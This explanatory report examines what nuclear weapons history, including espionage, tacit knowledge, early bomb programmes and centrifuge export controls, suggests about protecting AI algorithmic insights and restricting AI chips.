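# Denying know-how and denying hardware: which lessons from weapons programmes hold for AI algorithms and chips

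## What denying know-how and denying hardware mean

A government that wants to stop a rival from building a weapon can withhold the know-how or the materials and machines needed to build it. The United States has tried both since the 1940s, beginning with the atomic bomb. It now restricts exports of the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI), and security researchers have started to ask whether the ideas behind the leading AI models need guarding too.

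Know-how denial means keeping a rival from learning how to build something. Governments pursue it through secrecy, controls on publication and limits on the movement of people. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) recounts how the United States gave former Soviet weapons scientists grants for peaceful work after the Cold War, so that they would not sell their expertise to states trying to recruit them. Hardware denial means keeping a rival from getting the materials, machines or chips it needs to build or run something. For a bomb, these are mainly enriched uranium or plutonium and the plants that produce them, and for AI they are mainly processors.

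A weapons programme also needs things that denying know-how or hardware does not easily block. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, lists fissile material, physicists, chemists, computing power and processing plants, but also money, a test site and institutions that can run a very large construction project.

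Know-how can be explicit or tacit. Explicit knowledge, such as a formula, a blueprint or computer code, can be put into words or symbols, so people can store and copy it. Tacit knowledge is what people learn by practice or from someone who already has the skill. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) define it as "knowledge that has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", a definition Carrigan adopts, and argue that it is crucial to weapons design.

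The parenthesis in that definition matters, as Carrigan's best example shows. Iranian engineers had the materials for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium by spinning it at 60,000 to 80,000 revolutions a minute, and plenty of information about how to build them. Many of the machines still went out of balance and broke apart, because technicians had assembled them with bare hands and left traces of sweat on the parts. Carrigan treats this as missing tacit knowledge, but any manual could have included the instruction to wear gloves. A leak can pass on an unrecorded fact like this in one sentence, whereas a manual skill such as welding takes a teacher or long practice. The Iranians also found the answer by themselves, after losing what Carrigan estimates was a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks.

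What a recipient can do with leaked or stolen knowledge depends on what it already knows. In *Absorptive Capacity*, a study of companies, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined a firm's absorptive capacity as its ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use. They held that this ability rests largely on prior related knowledge. For example, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than students who started with LISP. Firms that do their own research likewise make better use of other people's. A firm that stays out of a field early on may be unable to catch up later. Applied to states, this implies that the same blueprint is far more useful to a country with working laboratories than to one without. It also implies that denying hardware denies some know-how, because a rival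 without the machines cannot practise on them.

### How developers make and run a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model that ranks among the most capable at a given time. It is a neural network, made of many simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight. Developers give the model examples rather than writing rules for it, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. Training produces a file of weights, and anyone with that file and suitable chips can run the model. Some developers let anyone download the file, and their models are called open-weight models.

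The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes AI development in stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the model with less computing power and a good deal of human labour. Developers train it further on selected data, or reward the outputs they want and penalise those they don't. Inference means running the finished model each time somebody uses it. It now takes more computing power, because newer "reasoning" systems generate long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

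AI developers use most of their research computing for experiments rather than final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how three companies divided their spending on compute, the computing power used for AI work. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and the final training runs of its released models took 9.6% of that. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest paid for trials at various scales, artificial training data and models that were never released. The estimates depend on assumed chip prices and efficiencies and cover only three companies, but those companies differ greatly in size, and final runs took a minority of the spending at each.

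A follower that learned which experiments had succeeded could in principle avoid much of that spending. If followers do this, they should put a larger share of their compute into final training runs than the leader does. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

What a successful experiment yields is an algorithmic insight. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study of how developers could protect such knowledge, define the term as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system. They sort insights by the stage at which they enter:

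- Training. The transformer is a network design whose "attention" mechanism lets a model pick out the most relevant parts of its input. It replaced designs that worked through text in sequence, and it makes good use of many chips working in parallel.
- Post-training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers and further training rewards the kind they prefer.
- Inference. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next stretch of text and the large model checks it, which is faster than having the large model write every word.

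Some insights fit into a few sentences of conversation, like the rule about gloves, while others amount to tens of thousands of lines of code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. The transformer's central idea, for example, is among the most consequential in the field and also among the easiest to explain.

Model weights fit neither kind of denial neatly. They are not hardware, and although they can reveal something about how a developer built the model, they are valuable to a thief mainly because they can be used immediately. A stolen insight gives the thief no model, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add, in line with Cohen and Levinthal, that a training recipe is valuable only to someone who has the compute, data and engineers to use it, or who can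 sell it to someone who does.

Developers use compute to run experiments that lead to insights, and those insights reduce the compute that the next model needs. Chip controls may therefore slow a rival's learning as well as its production, and a leaked insight may make chip controls less effective.

### Five findings from weapons history

Writers on nuclear and other weapons programmes usually draw some version of the following lessons. The case histories and comparisons behind them come later.

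1. Documents alone transfer little without skilled people.
2. Spying speeds up an able rival but rarely supplies an ability that the rival could not have built for itself.
3. Knowing that a thing can be done is a large part of the secret.
4. Controls on equipment delay a programme, and they weaken as general manufacturing improves, as Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues.
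5. Secrecy slows the side that keeps it.

The Defense Science Board (1970), which advised the Pentagon, stated the third and fifth of these bluntly. Its task force on secrecy included Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb. The task force concluded that nobody had ever managed to keep the most important discoveries secret, such as the discovery that an atomic bomb can be made to work. It warned that classification can do more harm than good by stifling criticism and discussion at home. It guessed that tightly held information might stay secret for five years on average, but said no one should count on more than one year for vital matters. It wanted to keep secrecy mainly for detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques. The panel based these conclusions on its members' experience and judgement, and made no measurements.

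The findings support different policies. If documents convey little know-how, a government should worry more about where skilled people go than about what they publish. If the most important secret is that the technology works, a public demonstration reveals it, however closely the government watches its people and papers. An AI company makes such a demonstration whenever it releases a product with a new ability.

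### How researchers use the nuclear comparison

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, strategy or regulation. The works fall into four areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

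Hatz finds that few of these writers' arguments depend on the two technologies being alike. Some writers borrow vocabulary, as in a proposal that adapts mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure deters any state from seeking dominance. Others look for warnings, such as the failure of the 1946 Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to lock in American superiority. Still others cite the radical schemes of the 1940s to show that governments once took such ideas seriously, and that similar ones for AI therefore deserve consideration.

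The reviewed works are mostly sceptical of secrecy. According to Hatz's summary, Grace judges that the physicist Leo Szilard's efforts to keep fission research secret had limited or ambiguous success. Ord argues from the example of Soviet espionage that key AI ideas would leak even under security as tight as that of Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory, leaving rival teams close behind. Zaidi and Dafoe object that secrecy can damage an organisation's own deliberations and the trust that cooperation needs.

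The same literature also describes how AI differs from nuclear weapons. AI is software, which is hard to see and easy to copy, and it develops faster than institutions respond. Private companies lead the work, whereas states controlled early nuclear research. It would be hard to verify compliance with an AI agreement, although Baker, one of the writers in the review, thinks the problem is manageable if inspectors concentrate on chips. No event has yet produced a shared view of the danger, as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons.

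Many of the proposals treat chips like uranium, as a scarce physical input that governments can monitor. Even supporters concede that the comparison has limits. Chips are harder to detect because they emit no radiation. Developers can also release model weights, which has no equivalent in the nuclear case and may make hardware controls much less effective.

Hatz's conclusion that the analogy remains useful should be discounted somewhat. The review included only works that engage with a nuclear case or theory and make recommendations for AI, which excludes writers who think the comparison is not worth making. It also describes how people use nuclear history without testing whether the lessons they take from it are true. Several of the reviewed writers raise a deeper problem, which is that the atomic bomb is a single case and nobody can test how different secrecy rules in the 1940s would have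 changed the outcome.

### Three proposed differences

Three differences bear most directly on denial. This report treats them as claims to test, although people often assert them as settled. There is already some reason to doubt each one.

AI ideas can spread fast without being shared openly. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, calls the speed of diffusion the key difference from nuclear technology, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* judges that any new frontier capability will probably be widely available in less than a year. If that is right, denying know-how has very little time to work. Some developers publish a great deal, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how most of the advanced models are developed. Denain and Wu list other ways followers can keep pace: rumour,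 training on a leading model's outputs, working backwards from its behaviour, or simply learning that something is possible. A short gap between leader and follower does not show which of these the follower relied on, or whether it made the discovery independently.

Another claim is that AI secrets will leak through staff and products whatever the rules, because the leading developers are companies that hire from one another and sell access to their models, and Los Alamos did neither. But companies have long guarded trade secrets, and the Defense Science Board likened the technical information most worth classifying to what industry already treats as proprietary. Soviet spies also penetrated Los Alamos despite its fences. The difference may be one of degree, in which case the useful evidence is how much leaks and how soon.

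The remaining claim, which is not among the differences that Hatz lists, is that AI needs hardware continuously. A finished bomb can be stored, but an AI model uses chips every time it runs, and staying at the frontier takes more of them each year. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year in November 2026. If the need is continuous, denying hardware could keep hurting a rival that already had all the know-how, whereas controls on uranium cannot do this to a state with a finished arsenal. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one) and methods for spreading work across many sites have together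 made large central clusters less necessary for many projects. The spending figures are also for companies at the frontier, and a rival content to stay some months behind may need far less compute.

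## Case histories of the bomb: how much secrecy and spying mattered

Two common lessons from weapons history are that documents transfer little without skilled people and that spying mostly helps those who could have succeeded without it. Both lessons rest largely on the early atomic bomb programmes, which help to test them because they drew on different sources of knowledge. The Soviet Union had stolen plans, Britain had scientists who had worked on the original bomb, and China had several years of Soviet help until that help ended.

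### The argument from tacit knowledge

In 1995 MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that the world could, in a qualified sense, uninvent the bomb, which people often say is impossible. If building a bomb takes skill that exists only in people, the skill can die with them, and a pause in design and production of about two generations might be long enough for that to happen. Engineers would still have the textbooks and drawings, but they would have to reinvent the weapon, which might be no easier than inventing it had been. MacKenzie reprinted the article almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

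Their evidence starts with how badly physicists underestimated the work needed to build the bomb. When the Los Alamos laboratory opened in 1943, the idea of the bomb was essentially complete, and new recruits could learn it in five lectures. Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join, because the bomb would be easy to build once there was enough plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought in 1942 that about six people could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the site provided for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

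Some of that growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site, but much of it came from work the physicists had expected to be routine. In 1944 they found that plutonium from reactors behaved differently from their tiny laboratory samples. This ruled out the simpler of two bomb designs for plutonium, and Oppenheimer nearly resigned. The other design required fluid dynamics, and their first efforts at it were too formal and mathematical. They gained much of the physical intuition they lacked from conversations with Geoffrey Taylor, a very experienced British visitor.

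Taylor's contribution looks like tacit knowledge passing from one person to others. The growth in staff is weaker evidence of tacit knowledge. It shows that nuclear physics was not enough, but what was missing might have been knowledge of metallurgy and engineering that people can write down. MacKenzie and Spinardi raise this objection themselves. They think the historical evidence is against it, but they admit that historians had not gathered that evidence with this question in mind.

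They also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. By the 1980s designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, yet they thought a prediction "pretty good" if the explosion came within 25 per cent of it. They made up for this imprecision with judgement, which newcomers learned by working beside senior colleagues. A physicist with the right background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer tried to put all of this into a classified textbook but failed. By one interviewee's count, the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

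These people had a motive to stress their own judgement, because many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing and the case for testing was stronger if computers could not replace experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi answer that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement, and neither did the laboratories' computing specialists. A more serious limit is that almost all the interviewees had worked on advanced weapons with little margin for error, while simpler designs tolerate more error. The interviews are therefore better evidence about maintaining a sophisticated arsenal than about building a first bomb.

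Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, comes closer to an experiment. It opened in 1952, and its cleared staff could read everything that Los Alamos had written down. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed, one so badly that the tower holding the device was still standing afterwards. Its first hydrogen bomb test, a year later, released less than a tenth of the expected energy, and it had no success until March 1955. However, its designers had chosen to try something new instead of copying Los Alamos, so missing skill is only one possible explanation. Every foreign programme that had tested a bomb by 1995 also seems to have succeeded at the first attempt, which MacKenzie and Spinardi concede counts against a strong version of their thesis. North Korea later became an exception when its first test, in 2006, produced a much smaller explosion than it had told China to expect.

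Dennis reviewed much of the same history for the CIA's journal in 2013 and reached a milder conclusion. He writes that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but it will not stop. He calls the lack of such knowledge a "show slower". The delay still helps other governments, because it gives diplomacy and economic pressure time to work.

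Dennis also stresses that skills do not stay tacit for ever. In the 1930s, despite the published papers, laboratories often could not build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, without a former student of its inventor. Companies now sell particle accelerators. The standard method for copying DNA once needed a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, but now it needs a machine and some training. If skills usually follow this course, denying a rival access to skilled people works best early, before suppliers have built the skill into equipment.

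Dennis relies on MacKenzie and Spinardi for several of his cases, so his agreement with them adds little independent support. Others have since used their idea more modestly. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex, along with its materials and institutions. For a government trying to hold back a rival, the number of years a newcomer loses by starting without the skill matters more than what may happen after two generations.

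### How the Manhattan Project leaked

The existence of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort to build the bomb, was never secret from Moscow. Soviet intelligence knew of Western bomb research by September 1941, well before Los Alamos existed, according to Mackenzie and Spinardi's newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* The news probably came from Britain, because Soviet agents had sources inside the British programme, according to a historian interviewed by the Nuclear Museum.

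The physicist Rudolf Peierls, who had worked at Los Alamos, gave more detail in 1995, when he reviewed David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* for The New York Review of Books. Soviet intelligence had obtained a British government report that concluded a bomb was feasible. The secrecy itself also revealed the project. The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics, correctly guessed why, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet programme.

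Inside the project, security officers relied on compartmentalisation, which meant telling people only what their own jobs required. But some jobs required people to know a great deal. The most damaging example was Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy and German-born physicist in the British team. According to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, he was one of only three Britons with complete access to Columbia University's research on enriching uranium. He then spent almost two years at Los Alamos. The British had vouched for him, and the Americans accepted their word without further inquiry.

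The other spies the committee described had narrower jobs. David Greenglass was an army sergeant and machinist at Los Alamos who, by his own testimony, learned far more than his duties required. Allan Nunn May, a British physicist in the Canadian project, visited the Chicago laboratory three times and wrote the Soviets an overall report on what he knew. Greenglass had joined the Young Communist League as a teenager, and May had been a Communist before the war. Guards and fences did little to stop any of them because they all had passes.

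Compartmentalisation may still have limited what Fuchs could give away. He knew much more about enriching uranium than about the reactors that make plutonium. The committee thought this would have left a broad gap in Soviet knowledge until another informant, or the Soviets' own scientists, filled it. It suspected, without proof, that Bruno Pontecorvo, a reactor specialist who fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, might have been that informant. Compartmentalisation could limit what any one spy gave away, but was much less useful against several spies with different jobs.

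Soviet intelligence obtained thousands of pages of stolen material. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a set of reading notes on a history of the hydrogen bomb, quotes a September 1944 letter in which the head of the Soviet project mentions about 3,000 pages of new material. A physicist who joined the Soviet intelligence service after the war found about 10,000 pages in its safes.

American investigators did not find every spy either, so any count of the project's leaks is a minimum. In 1951 the committee could name three people who had definitely passed on secrets while working on the project. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project* (2019) reported on another, Seborer, whose role had stayed hidden for 70 years. Nobody has yet established exactly what he handed over.

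### The Soviet bomb: plans without people

No Soviet scientist worked on the Manhattan Project, and no member of the Manhattan Project joined the Soviet bomb project. The Soviet Union had capable physicists, although Peierls thought it was not especially strong in nuclear physics. It also had the Smyth Report, the American history of the project published in 1945, and it received a steady supply of stolen documents. The most valuable of these was a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, with a diagram, which Fuchs handed to a courier in Santa Fe in June 1945.

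For the first few years the Soviets made little use of what they stole. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, could read the intelligence but could not show it to his colleagues. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), drawing on Holloway's book, recounts that he instead proposed promising lines of research at meetings and seminars, and the physicists then did the work themselves. Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, feared that the documents were a British trick. Soviet leaders were well informed about the American project by the summer of 1945 but still felt no urgency.

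Immediately after Hiroshima, in August 1945, Stalin ordered a crash programme and told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he needed. Soviet leaders had had documents about the bomb since 1942, but they funded only a modest effort until they saw that one worked. This is probably the best single piece of evidence that knowing a thing can be done is a large part of the secret. But other circumstances had also changed. In 1942 the German army was deep inside the country and Stalin had few resources to spare, and by 1945 he had a new reason to want a bomb because the Americans had one.

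The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after its crash programme began. The designers had decided that copying the American bomb was safest, but they had to check everything in Fuchs's description because they could not be sure it was reliable. Yulii Khariton, who led the design work, first asked for 70 people but needed many times that number. He later said that the information from Fuchs did not substantially reduce the experimental work.

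American officials at the time thought spying had saved the Soviets a good deal of time. *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, a news report of November 1950, says that Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, thought Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that Fuchs, Pontecorvo, May and Greenglass together had saved the Soviets 18 months or more. On that estimate, without the spies the Soviet Union would have tested its first bomb in early 1951 or later.

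The committee's main reason was that the spies had saved the Soviets from expensive mistakes. The United States had built three plants to enrich uranium by three different methods, because nobody knew which would work best. The method Fuchs had worked on turned out to be far better than the others. MacKenzie and Spinardi report that the stolen data and the Smyth Report gave the Soviets the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once. The Soviets could have skipped many of the dead ends and still had to do all the laboratory work on the route they chose, so the committee's reason is compatible with Khariton's statement.

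Both estimates are judgements rather than measurements. Dean and the committee could not see Soviet records, and the committee reached its figure by imagining how far ahead the American project would have been with the same head start. Khariton had his own reason to play down the help. It is also unclear how the lengths of the two projects compare, because the answer depends on when one starts counting. MacKenzie and Spinardi say the Soviets took slightly longer than the Americans, whereas Peierls says they took about the same time. If the baseline can shift by a year, nobody can confidently use it to calculate a saving of 18 months.

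The supply of material probably limited the Soviets more than the design did. Kurchatov had very little uranium until the Soviets obtained it from East Germany and Czechoslovakia and then put prisoners to work in new mines in Central Asia. The reactor that made the plutonium started up only in June 1948, 14 months before the test. Even with perfect plans, the Soviets could not have built a plutonium bomb before then. An AI developer that stole a training method but had to wait for chips would be in a similar position.

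The people who built the Soviet atomic bomb went on to build a hydrogen bomb with almost no help from spies. Fuchs had reported on one meeting he attended about it, but the ideas discussed there turned out to be misleading, and Holloway found no evidence of later leaks. The Soviets tested a thermonuclear weapon of their own design in August 1953, four years after their first atomic bomb, while the Americans had taken seven years over the same step. By 1953 the Soviets had the laboratories, factories and trained staff that they had lacked in 1945. But spying cannot have been the source of their ability, because they kept up the pace after spying stopped being useful.

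### Britain and China: help that stopped

In 1946 the United States passed a law that ended atomic cooperation with Britain. Under the wartime agreement, the British team had left its written records at Los Alamos. But Britain still had more than twenty scientists who had worked there, across many of the laboratory's divisions and some in central roles. They wrote a manual from memory, which they hoped would let Britain copy the American bomb without repeating the work. Fuchs was especially helpful because his spying had left him with an excellent memory of the work and, unlike his colleagues, he had taken documents with him.

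The hope came to little. The British scientists could list the bomb's parts and explain how it worked, but they did not know how to make many of them. They had to repeat experiments whose results were in the files at Los Alamos. A 1944 plan had allowed for fewer than 400 staff for reactors and weapons combined. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. The team changed the design twice, partly because it thought the American way of loading the bomb onto an aircraft was unsafe. Britain tested its bomb in October 1952, after about five years.

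Dennis points out that Britain and the Soviet Union both drew on Fuchs, but that only Britain had him in person. Britain still took about a year longer, though it should have been quicker if hands-on experience mattered most. This is most likely because Stalin gave his programme everything it asked for, while other British organisations would not release skilled staff and Britain had less to spend on producing fissile material. The comparison suggests that money and political priority can make up for a lack of tacit knowledge. It does not show that tacit knowledge is unimportant, because British experience of Los Alamos was also patchy.

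The Soviet Union gave China a reactor, a cyclotron and design data for a uranium enrichment plant, and it trained thousands of Chinese nuclear engineers. In 1957 it also promised a prototype bomb, but it never delivered one. MacKenzie and Spinardi, citing a history by Lewis and Xue, report that the Chinese remembered the visiting Soviet weapons designers as "mute monks who would read but not speak". When the Soviet experts went home in 1960, two of these designers left behind shredded papers that the Chinese could still read and use.

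China tested its first bomb in 1964, about nine years after it started and four years after the Soviets left, and tested a hydrogen bomb three years later. As far as historians know, nobody in the programme had worked on another country's bomb. The effort took several hundred thousand people, including tens of thousands of peasants who learned to look for uranium and refine it. The Soviets had provided much of the hardware and general training, but they denied China know-how by refusing to supply a prototype bomb. That refusal may have delayed China by some years, but nobody can say how many.

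MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates allow a rough comparison of the five early programmes:

| Country | Start of bomb programme | First atomic test | Years taken | First hydrogen bomb test | Further years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 1952 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 1953 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 1957 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 1968 | 8 |
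| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | 1967 | 3 |

The four countries that followed the United States each took longer than it had to build an atomic bomb, even though they all knew that it was possible and some had detailed plans. This suggests that the obstacle was not a secret formula. But three of the four then moved from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than the United States had. MacKenzie and Spinardi take this to mean that tacit knowledge matters more for a country's first bomb than for later ones. A simpler reading is that a country with a working weapons industry is hard to hold back.

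Successful tests also changed views about which countries could build a bomb. Many people in France had thought that only a superpower could, but the British test of 1952 weakened that belief. France committed itself to a weapon two years later. China's test later showed poorer countries that they did not need to be highly industrialised to build one.

Pakistan had more direct help than any of these followers, if the reports are right. US officials have said that China gave it the detailed design of a bomb that had already worked, and Dennis cites news reports that China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982. Pakistan's engineers still took several years to master the design. This evidence is weak, because it comes from officials and journalists and Pakistan has published no account of its own. But it fits the British and Soviet experience, where a proven design still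 left years of work.

If documents do so little, new programmes must get their skills elsewhere. Carrigan finds that successful programmes hardly ever recruited foreign weapons scientists. They sent their own people to study abroad, often in civilian nuclear programmes, and brought them home. Five heads of South African laboratories, for example, had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and one of them later ran the country's Atomic Energy Board. The exodus of Russian scientists that Western governments feared never happened, but Russia did train hundreds of Iranians at its reactor sites. Governments that want to stop weapons skills from spreading may therefore need to watch their foreign students more closely than their weapons scientists.

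### A bomb on paper

In the 1960s Livermore ran a secret project called the Nth Country Experiment, the "Nth country" being whichever state might want a bomb next. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the laboratory chose three physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and knew nothing about nuclear weapons, and tested whether they "could produce a credible weapon design" from unclassified sources alone. The design had to be one that would give a small country real influence abroad. The physicists worked on it part-time for three years, finishing in 1967, and the laboratory judged that they had succeeded.

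This is strong evidence that by the 1960s secrecy no longer protected the basic design of an atomic bomb. The three had some advantages over an actual small country, such as an American scientific education, but a government could assign far more people to the job.

The experiment shows much less about building a bomb. Nobody made or tested the design, so the verdict means only that experienced designers expected it to work. Livermore's staff presumably expected the same of their first two devices, which failed in 1953 even though the staff had access to classified files. The three physicists also did not have to produce any uranium or plutonium, shape it, or make the other parts to the necessary precision. Los Alamos opened in 1943 with roughly what they produced, a sound idea on paper, and needed two more years and some 3,000 technical staff to build a bomb. Iraq had at least five designs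 by 1991 and still had no bomb.

A country that wants to keep others from getting the bomb therefore gains little by hiding the general design but may gain more by hiding how to manufacture it. The Defense Science Board gave similar advice in 1970.

### What a few selected cases can prove

One success is enough to refute a claim that something is necessary. The Chinese bomb shows that a country can build a bomb without anyone who has worked on one before, and the Soviet hydrogen bomb shows that an able programme can continue without stolen plans.

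The cases are much weaker evidence of how long secrecy delays a rival. The Soviet Union, Britain and China differed in what they knew, but also in wealth, urgency, industry and access to uranium, and three countries are too few to separate these influences. Each also had to design a weapon and produce the material for it at the same time. MacKenzie and Spinardi say this makes it impossible to work out from the record how many months or years design takes. The later programmes are little help, because governments have hidden them and reports of foreign assistance are hard to check.

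The choice of cases probably also makes secrecy look weaker than it was. Historians write mostly about programmes that produced a bomb, whose governments were willing to spend enormous sums and wait for years. If a government looked into building a bomb but gave up because it lacked the experts, that would be a success for know-how denial, but it might leave little evidence for historians.

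## Comparisons across weapons programmes: what equipment controls achieved

A handful of early bomb programmes cannot show how far a lack of equipment holds a country back. Researchers have since compared larger numbers of programmes, including several that failed. Most of these studies look at the production of enriched uranium or plutonium, because that is the hardest step in building a bomb.

Of the equipment subject to controls, scholars have studied the gas centrifuge most closely, the machine that gave Iran's technicians much trouble. Burr's *The United States and Gas Centrifuge Technology* traces the American policy of denying it to other countries back to 1954. From 1960 the United States had an understanding with Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to keep the technology secret. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the Netherlands for the European enrichment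 company Urenco, nevertheless copied centrifuge blueprints in the 1970s and used them in Pakistan.

### A fixed requirement and rising industry

Kemp, an MIT professor who had advised the State Department, compared centrifuge programmes around the world to see whether controls of this kind could have stopped them. He counts 21 programmes in an interview about his 2014 article, MIT News' *3 Questions*, while the article's abstract refers to twenty countries. The figures are compatible, since one country can run two programmes. Kemp interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran, and studied what building a centrifuge requires of its builders.

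Fourteen of the twenty countries in Kemp's article obtained centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources", as quoted in Nextgov's *Expert*. Kemp thinks many or most developing countries could now find those resources. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, cites the same article for a count of thirteen countries that had no outside help, and adds that several others could have managed without it. The counts differ because needing few resources is a different test from needing no help, but about two thirds of the countries passed each one.

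Kemp concludes that technology was once a real barrier, but that the barrier wore away during the 1970s and 1980s for two reasons. The first was a better enrichment method. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes Kemp's description of the wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which employed some 12,000 people at its peak and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that fitted into a school cafeteria and made enough uranium for one bomb a year. Kemp put the price in 2014 at perhaps as little as $20 million.

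After that the requirement stopped falling and stayed level. A country needs no more skill to build a basic centrifuge today than it would have needed in the 1960s, and its engineers and workshops have had half a century to improve, so more and more countries have the skill to build one. A government trying to keep the old machine out of reach would have to restrict more and more of the equipment that ordinary factories use.

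The centrifuge's early history fits this account. The Manhattan Project tried centrifuges but could not make them reliable. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war, helped solve the problem in the Soviet Union. According to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008), American intelligence agents intercepted Zippe after his release in 1956, and he eventually agreed to repeat the work at the University of Virginia. New generations of American and European machines followed. In the 1950s even the United States gained a great deal from one man's experience, but most of the countries in Kemp's sample later managed without such a visitor. By then, skill had moved from people into equipment, as Dennis described in other fields.

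Government analysts reached similar conclusions in studies that were once secret. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes one by Union Carbide. The company's analysts expected highly industrialised countries such as West Germany or Sweden to need about five years to produce bomb-grade uranium with centrifuges, and countries with limited industry, such as Israel or Brazil, to need about six. If they were right, a much stronger industrial base would save only about a year. But these were forecasts, and the analysts had few programmes to check them against.

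Kemp's evidence has gaps too. He measured whether countries built centrifuges, not whether they built bombs, and some of the countries he counts as successes, such as Italy and Sweden, never made a weapon. The directors he interviewed had some reason to stress how well their teams had coped alone. Controls have also changed since then. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Road Ahead for Export Controls*, the main supplier countries agreed guidelines on dual-use equipment, meaning goods with both civilian and weapons uses, only in 1992. Kemp argues that present-day policies would not have stopped the historical programmes, but this is a judgement about what would have happened, since the countries that built centrifuges in the 1960s and 1970s did not face those policies.

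Nextgov reports that Kemp thinks the controls still limit the spread of high-performance centrifuges and other routes to a bomb. He does not want governments to abolish them, but he objects to relying on them to stop a country from making a basic centrifuge.

### Libya and Iraq: when organisation is the obstacle

Kemp concedes that Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed for reasons that had little to do with the difficulty of the machine. Their political and bureaucratic institutions kept them from running a research and development programme well enough.

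Libya overcame most of the technical barriers by buying technology abroad, but it never built a bomb. The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* reports that Libya's first purchase, in 1997, included enough centrifuges and parts for at least 220 machines. They came from the network through which Khan sold Pakistani technology, and Libya also received a bomb design. Britain and the United States persuaded Muammar Qaddafi to give up the programme, and most of the equipment went to the United States. Khan later said that the Libyans and Iranians "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". He had a motive to say so, having supplied them, but Libya's record supports the claim. Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* suggests another reason, that Libya may have wanted the programme partly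 as a bargaining chip. A government that does not much want a bomb will also organise the work badly, so outsiders cannot easily tell the two explanations apart.

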